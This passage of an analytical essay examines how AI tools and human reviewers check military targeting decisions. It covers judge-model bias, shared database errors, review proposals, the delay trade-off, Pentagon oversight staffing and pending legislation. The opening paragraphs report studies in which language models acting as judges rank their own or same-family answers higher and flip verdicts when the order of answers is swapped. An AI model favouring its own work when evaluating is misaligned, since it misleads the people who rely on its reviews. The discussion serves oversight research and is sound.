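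Models also favour their own work when they evaluate it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. Giving the models detailed scoring criteria did not remove the bias.

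The bias can extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that older open models gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. The judges changed their verdict in 55% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. If an analyst drafts a report with one company's model, the office should at least check it with another company's model, and run the check more than once with the material in a different order each time.

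Neither step helps if the models read the same outdated database. Suppose 20 of 1,000 entries are out of date, and two models read every entry perfectly. Both will approve the same 20 wrong targets. Adding a hundred more models would not fix this, even if their reasoning errors were unrelated. A weaker model that compared the entries with a public map would be a better check.

### Six proposals and the failures they address

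Most proposals for better review do not need AI. Each addresses a different weakness, and several might have changed the outcome of a case described earlier.

| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Case where it might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance labels naming the source of each important claim and the person who checked it | Readers mistake a guess for a finding | The Chinese ship |
| A required second source with a different origin | A shared error reaches both the claim and its check | Curveball, Minab |
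| Review time scaled to the possible harm | The most dangerous decisions get only a few seconds | Lavender |
| A reviewer with authority to stop the action | Someone sees the mistake but can only try to persuade others | The jets near USS Gettysburg |
| A log of overridden warnings | People dismiss warnings without having to explain why | The Minab alerts |
| Near-miss reporting | Other offices repeat a mistake they never heard about | The Chinese ship |

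Provenance labels would have helped less at Minab than with the Chinese ship, because a label at Minab could accurately have named the official database as the source. Requiring a second source is the better remedy for Minab, as long as staff count where the information originated, not how many agencies or programs reported it. But some real threats are known from only one source, and a strict two-source rule would prevent commanders from responding to them. Commanders could make an exception for steps they can reverse, such as following a ship.

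Reviewers could spend more time on the targets where a mistake would kill the most people. With 100 hours for 1,000 targets, an even split gives each target six minutes. Spending 45 minutes on each of the 100 highest-risk targets would leave 100 seconds for each of the other 900. Choosing the 100 is difficult because a school recorded as a barracks may not look like a target that needs extra care. Staff could run the public map comparison first and move every target with a conflicting listing into the longer review.

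A reviewer who can stop an action will soon block too much if superiors blame the reviewer for every mistaken strike but never for a missed threat. One compromise is a temporary hold that a more senior commander can lift by signing a written reason. This would also create a log of lifted holds. If auditors examined 50 of them and found that the reviewer had been right in 5, the command would know that about one in ten decisions to lift a hold was a mistake. Without such audits, the log would show who was responsible for each decision but not how often those decisions were wrong.

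Near-miss reports take little effort, but people will submit few of them if admitting an error damages their careers. Commanders would also have to avoid ranking offices by the number of reports, because an office that reports ten near misses may be more honest, rather than more careless, than one that reports none.

### When delay costs lives

Officers can fairly object that people also die because of the time spent checking. Pete Hegseth made a broader version of this argument about AI development in January 2026, when he said that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment" (quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

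The objection is strongest for a target such as a mobile missile launcher. Suppose that waiting an hour lets one launcher in 50 fire, and that each one that fires kills five people. The delay then causes an average of 0.1 deaths per target. Suppose also that one target in 100 is really something else, that a mistaken strike kills 20 civilians, and that the check catches half the mistakes. The check then prevents an average of 0.1 deaths per target, the same number that the delay causes. A ten-minute check that caught as many mistakes would be clearly worthwhile, and so would an hour's check of a building, since it can't move.

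Software could reduce the delay by making the first comparison in seconds. In the earlier example, it flagged 125 of 1,000 targets, so only those would have to wait while a person examined the evidence. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because some of the 125 would be real threats that are about to move.

Legally, which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances, but Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force can't create its own time pressure by choosing a faster method and then use that pressure to excuse a missing check. This reasoning fits Minab well, since the United States helped choose the date of the attack, but it fits Gettysburg much less well, because the crew did not choose how quickly missiles might arrive. A commander could reply that a surprise attack also saves lives, but he would have to show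 why surprise required striking the building in Minab on the first day.

### Too few staff and few binding rules

Better review also needs people to test the software. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. It surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 projects that use AI, including tools that automatically identify targets.

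KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the tools in operations. This may be a good sign, because teams are supposed to look for risks. More worryingly, four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the tool after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and a sample of ten can't represent 300. But if an army doesn't monitor its software, it can't know whether a checker that worked in testing still works in a new country.

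The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules. The division that helps people apply them had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan remained unfinished. A council where different parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter.

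GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed, but officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on two older recommendations, on who is responsible for AI work and on identifying the AI workforce. GAO believes responsible practices help the military adopt AI faster, which partly answers Hegseth. Even a fully staffed division of ten people could not review individual targets, but it could help each command test its tools.

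A Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, deals mainly with the companies that supply the software. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the bill's rules for AI contractors with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more. These contractors would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

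These reports could warn the Pentagon about a faulty model, but the bill only requires companies to report. An analyst who misused a chatbot, or a commander who ignored an alert, would not have to report anything. The same timetable could work well for reporting near misses inside the military.

The House's 2027 defence bill comes closer to addressing target review, because it would extend the policy on autonomous weapons to planning software. The provision will bind the Pentagon only if it stays in the final act. Even then, the Pentagon would determine what reviewers must do when it rewrote the policy, since the House text does not set a minimum review time or require a second source.

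Human Rights Watch went much further in its recommendations for UN talks in Geneva in June 2026, calling for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states guaranteed meaningful human control, reliable data and systems whose outputs people can trace and explain. States would also have to keep the speed and scale of these systems within what their users can mentally handle. It separately asked states to develop common practices for testing and for reviews after attacks.

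The recommendations are not binding, and the countries that benefit most from AI targeting have the least reason to accept a moratorium. It is also unclear how a moratorium would treat AI used as a checker. A program that finds a school on a map gives commanders a reason not to attack, so its output is hardly the basis for a strike. But if the program finds nothing and an officer approves the target for that reason, its output is part of the case for attacking.
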